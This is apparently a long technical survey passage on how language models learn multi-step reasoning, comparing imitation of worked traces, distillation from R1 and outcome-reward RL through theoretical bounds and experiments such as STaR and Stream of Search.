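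Real models have adjustable numerical parameters, so the set of rules can be infinite. Theorists then often measure its richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. For rules with VC dimension $d$, Joshi and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows at most like $d \log T$ when the steps are shown. With only final answers, some sets of rules need a number of examples that grows like $dT$. A shown chain of $T$ tokens splits into $T$ ordinary next-token examples. If the chain is hidden and each token is 0 or 1, up to $2^T$ chains could have come before the answer.

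The larger difference is in computing time. Even if 2,000 answers are enough to single out a good rule, finding it may require trying every candidate. With the steps shown, the learner has to solve only one ordinary next-token problem. Linear programming does this efficiently for rules that compare a weighted sum of recent bits with a threshold. If certain small circuits are hard to learn, no efficient algorithm can learn these rules from answers alone well enough to do reliably better than guessing. That assumption follows from standard ones in cryptography, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption.

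Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) have since removed the remaining $\log T$. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, they prove that the number of examples need not depend on chain length when the steps are shown. With answers only, the number can grow at nearly any rate between constant and proportional to $T$. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has a similar result for learners that receive problems one at a time, under a stricter condition on the rules.

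| | Steps shown | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed, finite number of rules | No dependence on $T$ | No dependence on $T$ |
| Examples needed, finite VC dimension | No dependence on $T$ | From constant to proportional to $T$ |
| Computing time, linear threshold rules | Polynomial | Not polynomial, under cryptographic assumptions |

Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proves that the number of examples needed is also independent of chain length under a stricter standard, in which one wrong token makes the whole trace count as wrong. Li's bound depends only on how hard it is to learn to predict a single token. Li's method is too slow to be practical, but Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the same bound for binary tokens with a simple method.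 They train several models on random resamples of the traces and choose each token by a vote among the models. The vote can be right at each step even if every individual model is wrong somewhere. For chains of 10,000 tokens and a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, their formula gives 21 models. A single model that fits all the training traces can still need a number of examples that grows with $\log T$, although $\log T$ only doubles when the chain grows from 100 tokens to 10,000.

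All of these results assume that one fixed rule generated every trace, that the learner's set of rules contains that rule, and that each problem has exactly one correct chain. These assumptions can fail, because people solve the same problem in different ways and a model may not be able to reproduce everything its teacher does. Such failures matter most for the best-known objection to learning long chains by imitation.

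### Whether errors accumulate

The objection rests on the arithmetic given earlier for long prompted solutions, in which 99% accuracy per step gives about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suspected that this compounding of errors is a fundamental limit of next-token prediction, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

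The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a 1% error rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask what error rate would remain after training. A rule that errs independently on 1% of steps makes at least one error in 63% of 100-step traces. Its chance of matching 20 such traces in full is about two in a billion, so if the learner can also choose the correct rule, training on a moderate number of traces will favour it. Longer traces give the learner more chances to rule out an error-prone rule.

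Another part of the worry is that the model trains on the demonstrator's text but has to continue its own. Foster and colleagues deal with this by looking at the first mistake. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the model's first departure comes after text that the demonstrator would also have written. The chance of departing somewhere is therefore the same whether one checks the model against the demonstrator's text or lets it write freely. Later mistakes may be much worse, but if the only reward is for the final answer, there is only one reward to lose. This leads to the bound

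$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\pi^*$ the demonstrator, $\hat\pi$ the trained model, $R$ the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate models, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. The length of the chain doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidates, a total reward of at most 1 and $\delta = 0.01$, about 15,300 demonstrations bring the model within 0.01 of the demonstrator's average reward, whether a solution takes 100 steps or 10,000.

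The bound can depend on length under other conditions. If each step had its own parameters, the number of demonstrations needed would grow with the number of steps. If each step earned its own reward, $R$ would grow with length. If the demonstrator's choices vary, as people's do, halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, even with a single final reward. The bound still doesn't depend on length in that case, but with a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations can grow with the square of the length.

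Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks at controlling a simulated walking figure and playing an Atari game. Longer episodes didn't make the imitators noticeably worse. On a third task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order, the error rose with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the network being imitated, which needed larger weights to handle longer strings and so was harder to copy. Hard mathematics problems may be more like the bracket task than the walking task, since a longer proof usually needs more ideas as well as more steps.

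The bound also fails if no available model matches the demonstrator, which is likely when a small model learns from the traces of a much stronger one. Rohatgi and colleagues study this case. If the best available model differs from the demonstrator by $\varepsilon^2$, measured by comparing their probabilities for whole sequences, next-token training can produce a model that differs by on the order of $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the sequence length. They prove that every training objective that sums a loss over tokens has this problem in the worst case. An estimator that compares whole sequences avoids it, but takes an impractical amount of computation. For one simple family of models, they also show that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth with length, again under a cryptographic assumption.

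So 37% is not a ceiling on what imitation can achieve over 100 steps, but errors can still compound when the student can't represent what its teacher does. A common remedy is for the teacher to correct the student's own attempts, as in on-policy distillation. Foster and colleagues prove that when their conditions hold, this can't improve the guarantee in general, but they also construct cases where it helps a great deal. In one, the teacher's first move is very complicated to copy, but recovering from a wrong first move is easy. If the teacher shows the student how to recover, the student never has to learn the complicated move.

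### Two chains and a reward for the right end

RL on final answers seems harder than learning from worked steps. Training provides no worked steps, and Joshi and colleagues' hardness result rules out an efficient method that learns every rule of the kind they study from final answers alone. Where RL works, the starting model or the choice of problems must make the task easier.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which one can follow the whole process. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point. The model has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. If the chains are 3→6→1 and 5→2→4 and the starting point is 3, the right answer is 1. The model may write other numbers first, and it stops as soon as it writes the end of either chain.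 The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0.5 on average.

A transformer that has to answer at once probably can't find the end of chains of every length, because its number of layers is fixed. With limited numerical precision, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that finding the end of a chain is at least as hard as computing the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements of five objects, which is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If it is, then for any fixed number of layers, some chain length keeps accuracy below 100% by a definite margin. Allowing a fixed number of intermediate steps doesn't help. If the model can write as many steps as it needs, one layer is enough, because at each step it only has to find the link that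 leaves the current point and write where it leads.

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't require the model to take the direct route. A model that usually steps backward, sometimes steps forward and almost never changes chains will wander for a very long time and still finish at the right end. Yet Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training moves toward the direct route. Their model starts with a slight preference for stepping forward over backward and some tendency to jump to the other chain. If a fixed share $c$ of the training problems start within a few steps of the end, then after a training time of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, where $n$ is the length of the chains, each step goes forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, on long problems as well as short ones. Because errors accumulate along a chain, a reliable 100-step solution needs an $\varepsilon$ well below 1%, which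 makes the bound on training time much larger.

Short problems matter because the untrained model sometimes makes long jumps. After such a jump, the symmetry of the two chains makes the model equally likely to reach either end, so the reward no longer depends on its earlier steps. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of a long jump. If the model starts two forward steps from the end, it avoids jumping 81% of the time, and its average reward can be as high as about 0.9. If it starts fifty steps away, it avoids jumping at most 0.5% of the time, so its average reward is within about 0.003 of 0.5 whatever else it does. A small improvement in its steps then barely changes the reward, which leaves almost no training signal. The same improvement changes the reward much more when the model starts near the end. The model uses the same parameters at every point in the chain, so what it learns near the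 end also applies farther away.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that learning fails if every training problem instead requires at least a fixed fraction of the full chain. The model's behaviour then barely changes from the start for a training time that grows exponentially with $n$. This is a failure of credit assignment more than of exploration, because the model still reaches the right end in about half of its attempts, but those successes contain almost no information about which steps were good.

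The proofs cover a single-layer model without the usual softmax in its attention. They also assume exact gradients, averaged over all possible attempts, and train only part of the model. In further experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of these simplifications and saw the same pattern. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, with rewards for correct answers to systems of arithmetic equations and for using the required format. They tested it on the hardest problems, at level 15:

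| Levels of the training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15, mixed evenly | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10, mixed evenly | 91.6% |

Training only on easier problems worked far better than training only on the kind of problem used in the test. Including easy problems also helped in a control experiment that kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Training only on very easy problems also failed. In a version of the task where the equations formed a single chain, 98 of 100 correct solutions first traced the chain back from the target and then computed the values in order.

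Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could already write worked solutions before this training. The model in the theorem also starts with an advantage, the slight preference for moving forward, and the theorem shows that RL can turn this into a reliable procedure. It doesn't explain where a model would get such a preference for the steps of a difficult proof.

### Rare solutions in the training text

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) uses parity to show that imitation can supply that head start. The inputs are strings of $d$ bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of all the bits. Most training texts give the answer immediately, but a share $p$ first give the running product after each bit, so each new token needs only one multiplication. A small transformer can represent the parity function directly, unlike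 the answer to the two-chain task, but learning parity from inputs and answers alone is believed to take a number of examples exponential in $d$.

Transformers trained from scratch on this mixture, with $p = 0.25$ and $d = 50$, learned the worked form and wrote it about a quarter of the time, always correctly. Otherwise they wrote a short answer that was no better than a coin flip. Random sampling therefore gave the right answer in $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 62.5\%$ of attempts. But when the software always picked the most likely token, accuracy stayed near 50%, even after about ten million training sequences.

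The reason is that the model either continues or stops at the second token. A worked solution begins with the first bit, and a short answer happens to begin with the same bit half of the time. After writing the first bit, a model that matches the training data continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$. At $p = 0.25$ these are 0.4 and 0.6, so the model is more likely to stop. Continuing becomes more likely only when $p$ exceeds one third, which is roughly where accuracy jumped in the experiments with 25 bits.

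RL then needed only a few updates to reach 100%, and the typical response grew from one token to 50. The proof uses a simple form of RL, repeated rejection fine-tuning with a reward that checks the whole chain. At $p = 0.25$, 80 attempts include 20 worked solutions, all correct, and 60 guesses, of which 30 are correct. Training on the 50 correct attempts raises the share of worked solutions to 40%, already above the threshold, and another round raises it to 57%. The ratio of worked solutions to guesses doubles each round, so six rounds would be enough even if only 1% of the original texts were worked. Tsilivis and colleagues prove for a linear model that the procedure takes polynomial time unless worked examples are exponentially rare.

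Here RL increased how often the model used a method it had already learned by imitation, much as a different first token brought out worked solutions from PaLM-2 Large. RL didn't discover a new method, since the training text contained complete worked solutions and the model could already write them. It only had to favour attempts with steps over attempts without them, which doesn't require crediting individual steps. Even without RL, 62.5% of the imitation-trained model's sampled attempts are right, so a majority vote over 101 of them would be right more than 99% of the time. After RL, the model needs only one attempt.

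RL also depended on what the model had already learned by imitation. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to RL too early, responses grew longer but accuracy sometimes didn't improve. They found the same dependence in multiplication. A small transformer trained on five-digit problems, a quarter of them with worked steps, went from almost no correct answers to nearly 100% after RL. With seven-digit numbers and worked steps in only 10% of the examples, the model didn't learn to write out the steps in any of three runs, so RL had no worked solutions to reinforce.

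Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 3B, on GSM8K solutions, keeping the reasoning in only 5% of them, and then applied RL. The model quickly caught up with one fine-tuned on the full reasoning, then kept improving, with solutions that no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. They suggest that the model first recovered the rare solutions that included reasoning and later drew on its pretraining. Their theory covers only the first phase.

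### From short problems to long ones

If a model has never seen a complete solution, its chance of sampling one can shrink exponentially with the number of steps. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, avoids this. It represents reasoning as a tree in which the model chooses among several permitted options at each step.

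Suppose a problem takes six steps with ten equally likely options at each, and only one path is correct. Sampling finds that path about once in a million attempts. If the model instead trains on the one-step version, then the two-step version, and so on, mastering each before moving on, it has to find only one new step per stage. That takes about ten attempts per stage, or 60 in all. In general, if learning the full task directly takes $C^L$ attempts for $L$ stages, the curriculum takes about $L\,C^{q}$, where $q$ is a small number that depends on how much harder each stage is than the one before. Bu and colleagues prove a gap of this kind, exponential versus polynomial, for RL on a simplified transformer.

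The stages can be shorter problems, or full problems with part of the solution given as a hint that shrinks over time. The hints have to come from correct solutions, so a curriculum that uses them combines demonstrations with RL. Bu and colleagues treat the two-chain result as an instance of their argument, although it mixes short and long problems together instead of presenting them in order. The model still learns from the short ones first because only they give it a usable signal.

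A model can also learn to solve longer problems without any reward, by imitating itself. In *Transformers Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues study transformers that learn from worked chains of a fixed length to track a changing state through a list of actions. If exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, the model can handle much longer chains than it trained on. If many different actions have the same effect on a state, irrelevant parts of the prompt compete for the model's attention, and it can only handle chains up to a fixed multiple of the training length. Even then, training on its own solutions lets it solve problems twice as long, and repeating this doubles the length again. This works because the model's solutions at each length are already reliable enough to serve as training examples for the next.

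It is unclear whether hard problems divide into such manageable steps for a large model. Bu and colleagues assume that the base model assigns comparable probability to every permitted option, including the right one. If a proof depends on an idea that the model assigns a probability of one in a billion, adding one step at a time still leaves a stage that takes about a billion attempts. A curriculum also needs easier problems whose solutions lead into the harder one, and these are plentiful in arithmetic but often missing in research mathematics.

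## Training on demonstrated reasoning traces

The proofs about imitation assume that the student model can represent the rule that produced the traces. Nobody knows how to check this assumption for a large language model, but researchers can train one model on another's traces and test how well it reasons afterwards. This method, distillation, has produced the strongest evidence that imitation can teach long chains of reasoning.

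### The students of R1

While training R1, DeepSeek sampled solutions from the partly trained model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned six smaller open models on the whole set, with no RL afterwards. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1, which has 671 billion. A 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek trained with RL instead scored 47%.

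Three other groups soon got large gains from far fewer traces, each starting from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 17,000 traces from R1. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 traces from a Google reasoning model, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 solutions from R1 and several other sources.

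| Student | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 | 800,000 | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1 | 800,000 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (Li and colleagues) | R1 | 17,000 | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (*s1*) | Gemini Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (*LIMO*) | R1 and others | 817 | 57.1% |

Before this training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.7% in Li and colleagues' test. The *s1* model rose to about 57% when the software kept it from finishing early, without any further training. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the three small-data results are within about two problems of each other. DeepSeek's larger set seems to have helped its student model solve about five more problems, although that model started from a different version of Qwen2.5-32B.

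A model probably couldn't learn competition mathematics from 817 examples alone. Ye and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already supplied the knowledge, and that a few good traces showed the model how to use it. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues got similar results when they updated fewer than 5% of the parameters, using a method that usually works poorly for teaching new facts.

By 2026, developers rarely train reasoning models by imitation alone. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes SFT on long traces as a foundation that usually comes before RL. RL can still improve a model that has already learned from a strong teacher. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) applied RL to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student and reached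 39.3% on AIME 2024, up from the 28.9% that DeepSeek had reported. However, Yu and colleagues cite evidence that the student with the best score after SFT is not always the best one to continue training with RL, and that stopping SFT early can leave more room for RL to improve the model.

An imitator can sometimes outperform its demonstrator. People often explain the need for a second stage by saying that it can't, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, does. Suppose that a teacher takes the right step 70% of the time and otherwise makes scattered mistakes. A student that copied those probabilities perfectly and then always took the most likely step would always be right. Developers can also discard the teacher's failures before training. But neither technique gives the student any information about a method that the teacher never uses.

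### What the student copies

To find out which features of a trace matter, Li and colleagues damaged traces in different ways and trained a separate model on each version. They started with 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another Alibaba reasoning model, and again used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the student. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems:

| Training traces | Average score |
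|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All thinking deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit, while using wrong answers or randomizing most of the digits removed less than half of it. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its steps has little effect. Copying the style of the traces wasn't enough. After they deleted 67% of the steps, the student used words like "wait" 45 times as often as before, but its average score fell to 53.5%.

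That conclusion looks too strong given the row with all digits replaced, and a small calculation suggests why the score collapses so suddenly there. If 70% of digits are replaced by random ones from 0 to 9, the original digit still appears 37% of the time, because a random digit sometimes matches it. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student that learned these frequencies and wrote the most likely digit would still write the right one. Replacing 70% of digits may therefore have done little harm because most of the correct content was still recoverable. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the traces contain no arithmetic. Shuffling also damages content, since a step that uses a result may now come before the step that produced it.

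Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics, on only ten examples, going through them 20 times. The examples were ordinary worked solutions from the model's instruction-tuned version, much shorter than R1's traces. The average score over five sets of problems rose from 37.8% to 64.0%. Ten solutions with wrong answers raised it almost as much, to 62.6%. Solutions with shuffled steps gave 52.4%, and solutions containing garbled characters gave 51.6%. Ten examples with only an answer lowered the score to 8.3%.

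Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that SFT mostly teaches a format, that of writing solutions step by step. That seems right for ten examples, which can't contain much mathematics, and the collapse to 8.3% shows that ten examples can also easily undo the habit. This resembles the earlier finding that changing the first token was enough to get worked solutions from PaLM-2 Large. The size of the gain is less certain, because a base model's score depends heavily on how it is tested. Yang and colleagues report both 21.6% and 37.5% for the untrained model on college mathematics. The result also doesn't extend to the models distilled from R1, whose AIME scores required much more than formatting.

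Correctness matters more when the student lacks the skill. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained small base models on three kinds of solution: ones that people had written, ones from a larger model with right answers, and ones from the same larger model with wrong answers. These are results for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters:

| Problems | Human solutions | Model solutions, right answer | Model solutions, wrong answer |
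|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Countdown | none available | 36% | 16% |

Training on wrong-answer solutions beat training on correct human ones in every comparison. On MATH the margin is only about ten problems out of 500, and Chandra and colleagues report each model's best accuracy at any point in training, so this difference is weak evidence. The larger margin on GSM8K is stronger evidence. In Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, the base models solved almost nothing at first, and the models trained on correct solutions did about twice as well as the others.

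Part of the explanation is that a final answer doesn't reliably show whether the steps before it are sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the wrong-answer solutions and ten right-answer ones. Six of the wrong-answer solutions had only minor problems, and four of the right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed. In one problem, a student must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The correct answer is nine. The model found the three programmes that contain both mathematics courses, counted each of them three times, and got nine.

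Chandra and colleagues then asked the larger model for solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas, and mixed them into the correct set. The score on MATH fell from 23% to 18% when these made up 25% of the training set, and to 14% when they made up half. Training only on wrong solutions gave a score of 8%, below the 12% that Gemma-2-2B scored before any training. A student can evidently learn from a good attempt with a slip in it, but it also learns bad reasoning from bad examples.

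### Students and teachers that don't suit each other

Chandra and colleagues think the human solutions in that experiment, though correct, were worse teaching material because their wording was too unlike the student's own. At the start of training, the student's average loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.57 on the model's, so the human text was much less predictable to it. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without adding detail, scores on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter student and from 30% to 37% for one with 9 billion. For the larger student, the paraphrases led to higher scores than the model's own correct solutions. The paraphrases were only slightly more predictable than the originals, though, so clearer writing may also have helped.

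This fits the theory, in which errors can accumulate when no available student matches the teacher. Small students have the most trouble. Several studies reviewed by Yu and colleagues found that weak models struggle to learn from long traces and do better with shorter ones, or with traces from a teacher closer to their own size. One remedy is to train a medium-sized model first and let it teach the small one. But DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did learn from R1 using 800,000 examples, so the difficulty probably depends on the amount of data as well as the student's size.

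A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce better training traces. Yu and colleagues report that students can learn more from traces that move steadily toward a conclusion than from traces full of branches, even when a stronger model wrote the branching ones. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared models with people on six kinds of problem, including arithmetic and syllogisms. It found that students distilled from R1 copied its verbosity, but the length of their output no longer tracked problem difficulty as R1's did. Whether imitation or RL transfers better to unfamiliar problems is a separate dispute, which experiments with rewards address more directly.

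### Learning only from the shortest path

Backtracking means noticing a mistake and returning to an earlier choice. A flawless solution contains no examples of it. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove that the lack of such examples can make a very large difference in a simple maze.

The maze has a fork with $W$ branches, one of which leads to the target. Along each branch are $K$ pairs of points, and each pair is joined by $L$ parallel paths. The model chooses each move based only on its previous move and has no information about which branch is right, so it will often reach a dead end and have to return to the fork. After pretraining, it has learned the layout and picks among the available moves at random.

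Wei and Kim then fine-tuned the model on shortest paths to the targets, which taught it to keep going forward. Shortest paths never go backward, so its backward moves stayed as random as before. With $L = 5$, a model retreating from a dead end crosses back over a pair of points with probability 5/6. It then continues back with probability 1/6, since one move leads back and five turn it around. If it turns around, its training sends it all the way to the dead end again. It therefore gets past one pair with probability 5/36, and it must get past every pair in a row to reach the fork. About one retreat in 370 succeeds with three pairs, and about one in seven trillion with fifteen.

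The same model learned through RL to keep going in the direction it was already moving. The only feedback was a reward for reaching the target and a small penalty for every step. The model's own attempts included many dead ends, which added penalized steps, so training could correct this. With 15 branches of 15 pairs each, the trained model needed about 900 steps on average.

Finally, Wei and Kim fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the routes the RL-trained model had taken, including dead ends. Through imitation alone, the copy learned to backtrack about as efficiently as the RL-trained model. This experiment used the same pretrained model and loss as the shortest-path experiment and changed only the training text.

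Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, found a similar difference in real language models. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to navigate a graph while seeing only the exits from its current position. One version learned from 300 correct paths. For the other, a program checked the model's own attempts, and each failed branch became a training example in which the correct continuation was to return to a particular earlier point. The second version's success rate was 72.7 percentage points higher. The gain was largest on this task because it is nearly impossible without backtracking. It was 17 or 18 points on small Sudoku puzzles and 13 on a block-stacking task.

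The second version was trained only with SFT. But the model produced the training examples through exploration, and the checker identified where each attempt had gone wrong, so imitation was the last stage of a process that also included trial and error.

### Who did the trial and error

Distillation may depend on credit assignment that happens before the student is trained. DeepSeek had already been training R1's predecessor with RL when it sampled the 600,000 traces. QwQ and the Google model behind *s1* are also reasoning models of the kind that developers train with RL. If a trace includes a check at the right moment, perhaps rewards made such checks more likely in the teacher. On this view, distilled students are poor evidence that models can learn multi-step reasoning without credit assignment.

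The reply is that the student models trained on R1's traces still learned to reason by imitation alone, so a model can learn to reason without doing its own trial and error.

The objection and the reply are both right, because they address different questions. The reply is about what a single model needs in order to learn to reason, and the results from models trained on R1's traces are close to decisive on that. But those models' scores don't show how good reasoning arises, which is the subject of the objection. Testing that would require traces of the same quality from a source with no history of trial and error. Ordinary text doesn't qualify, since it draws on human trial and error.

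Developers usually keep only traces with right answers, which is a crude form of credit assignment. When Li and colleagues instead trained only on QwQ's failures, the average score fell by just 3.2 points. Most of the benefit must therefore come from how the teacher writes, whether or not it solves a given problem. If RL shaped that way of writing, the student learns it by imitation, without being trained on a reward.

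Some researchers doubt that copying text can transfer all of a teacher's reasoning ability. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLKD* that a reasoner chooses among several possible sub-problems at each step, but a trace records only the one it chose, so SFT reduces a branching set of decisions to a single sequence. They propose rewarding the student for choosing the same sub-problems as the teacher, in the same order. Their argument is strongest when there is one trace per problem. With many traces of similar problems, next-token training does teach how often the teacher takes each option, but not what would have happened after the options the teacher passed over. Finding that out requires trying them.

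### Solutions that leave out the search

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, apply a similar argument to the text that base models learn from. Textbooks contain finished solutions but omit the failed attempts, checks and sudden changes of plan that may account for most of the work. Xiang and colleagues call this missing process the "Meta Chain-of-Thought".

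Their example is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one of several points in the plane and rotates until it meets another, which becomes its new centre of rotation, and so on. Contestants had to prove that some starting line will use every point as a centre infinitely often. The proof starts with a line that has equally many points on each side. That balance never changes as the line turns, so after half a turn the line must have swept past every point. The proof takes a few minutes to follow and needs no advanced mathematics, but few contestants found it. Nothing in the problem suggests counting the points on each side, and the printed proof doesn't show how anyone thought of it.

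In symbols, let $q$ be the problem, $s$ the printed solution and $z$ the search that led to it. Then

$$p(s \mid q) = \sum_z p(s \mid z, q)\, p(z \mid q)$$

A model that has to write $s$ immediately must compute the equivalent of this sum within the fixed number of layers it has for each token. For easy problems, $z$ is short or unnecessary. For hard ones, the first line of the proof may depend on an hour of failed attempts. A model could write $z$ out as a chain of thought and use it, but its training data contains few examples of such a search.

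A result from Li and colleagues supports this. When they deleted all the thinking from the training examples but kept a complete final solution with a detailed explanation, the student scored 49.5%, worse than with no extra training. However, ordinary text must contain some of the search. Chen and colleagues report that base models, before any RL, can already carry out individual actions such as checking a result, but don't yet combine them into a sustained process. Forum threads, in which people correct each other, are one plausible source of these actions.

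If the problem is missing text, supplying it should help. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stream of Search*, using Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. To make 22 from 3, 5 and 7, a finished solution would be "3 × 5 = 15, 15 + 7 = 22". Someone searching for it might first try 3 + 5 = 8, find that neither 8 + 7 nor 8 × 7 gives 22, and go back to the start. Gandhi and colleagues wrote programs that searched this way, using simple rules to choose what to try next, and recorded every step as text. They then trained a 250-million-parameter transformer from scratch on half a million of these records, only about 57% of which reached the target.

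The model solved about 51% of new problems, while an identical model trained only on the shortest correct solutions solved about 26%. Imitation can therefore teach a model to search, including how to recover from a bad choice, if the training text shows the search. People had written the search rules by hand, so no RL-trained teacher was involved. Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own attempts, using rewards for right answers. It solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original programs could solve.

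The missing-process argument is therefore an objection to the usual training text more than to imitation. But more search isn't always better. Beresnev and colleagues cite two studies in which the value of backtracking depended strongly on the task, and branching traces can be harder to learn from. Countdown is also an unusually easy case, because a program can list every move and check whether it has reached the target. Nobody has comparable rules for finding a proof like the one about the rotating line. People could record themselves thinking aloud, but such transcripts are scarce. Most of the text that shows a long search through hard mathematics now comes from models like R1, and public collections contain more than a hundred thousand of R1's traces.

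## Training on rewards for final answers

Other models could learn from R1's traces only because DeepSeek had first trained a model by rewarding correct answers. Rejection fine-tuning falls between imitation and RL, because the model imitates its own solutions but only the correct ones.

### Imitating one's own successes

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with problems that had known answers but no worked solutions. They put a few worked examples in the prompt of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, and had it write a solution to each problem. They discarded the solutions with wrong answers and fine-tuned GPT-J on the rest. The fine-tuned model then wrote the next set of solutions, and the cycle repeated until accuracy stopped rising. To limit overfitting, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original GPT-J each time.

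This loop stalls on problems the model never solves, because they add nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the right answer as a hint and asked for a solution leading to it. If the solution reached that answer, they removed the hint and trained on the solution as if the model had found it unaided. In one of the examples they used to show the model how to do this, the question is where people put their grapes just before checking out. The answer marked as correct is "grocery cart", and the reason given is that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout.

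| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers without steps | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

CommonsenseQA offers five options per question, so guessing scores about 20%. The 72.5% score nearly matches the 73.0% that other researchers got by fine-tuning a GPT-3 model 30 times larger to answer directly. Hints made little difference on GSM8K, where they led to solutions for only another 0.5% of the training problems.

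The method worked best on addition. GPT-J at first got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without steps. Without hints, it stayed poor at each length until it was good at the one before. Bu and colleagues analyse this kind of curriculum, but here it arose without anyone arranging it. With hints, the model learned several lengths at once.

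The weak point is the filter, which checks only the final answer. On a five-option question, a bad argument reaches the right answer about a fifth of the time, and GPT-J's successes included arguments that just asserted that the chosen option had the required property. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more randomly to collect more right answers, but this made the models worse because more of those answers came with wrong reasoning. The written steps also gradually became meaningless. The loop also needs some successes to start from, and GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on addition.

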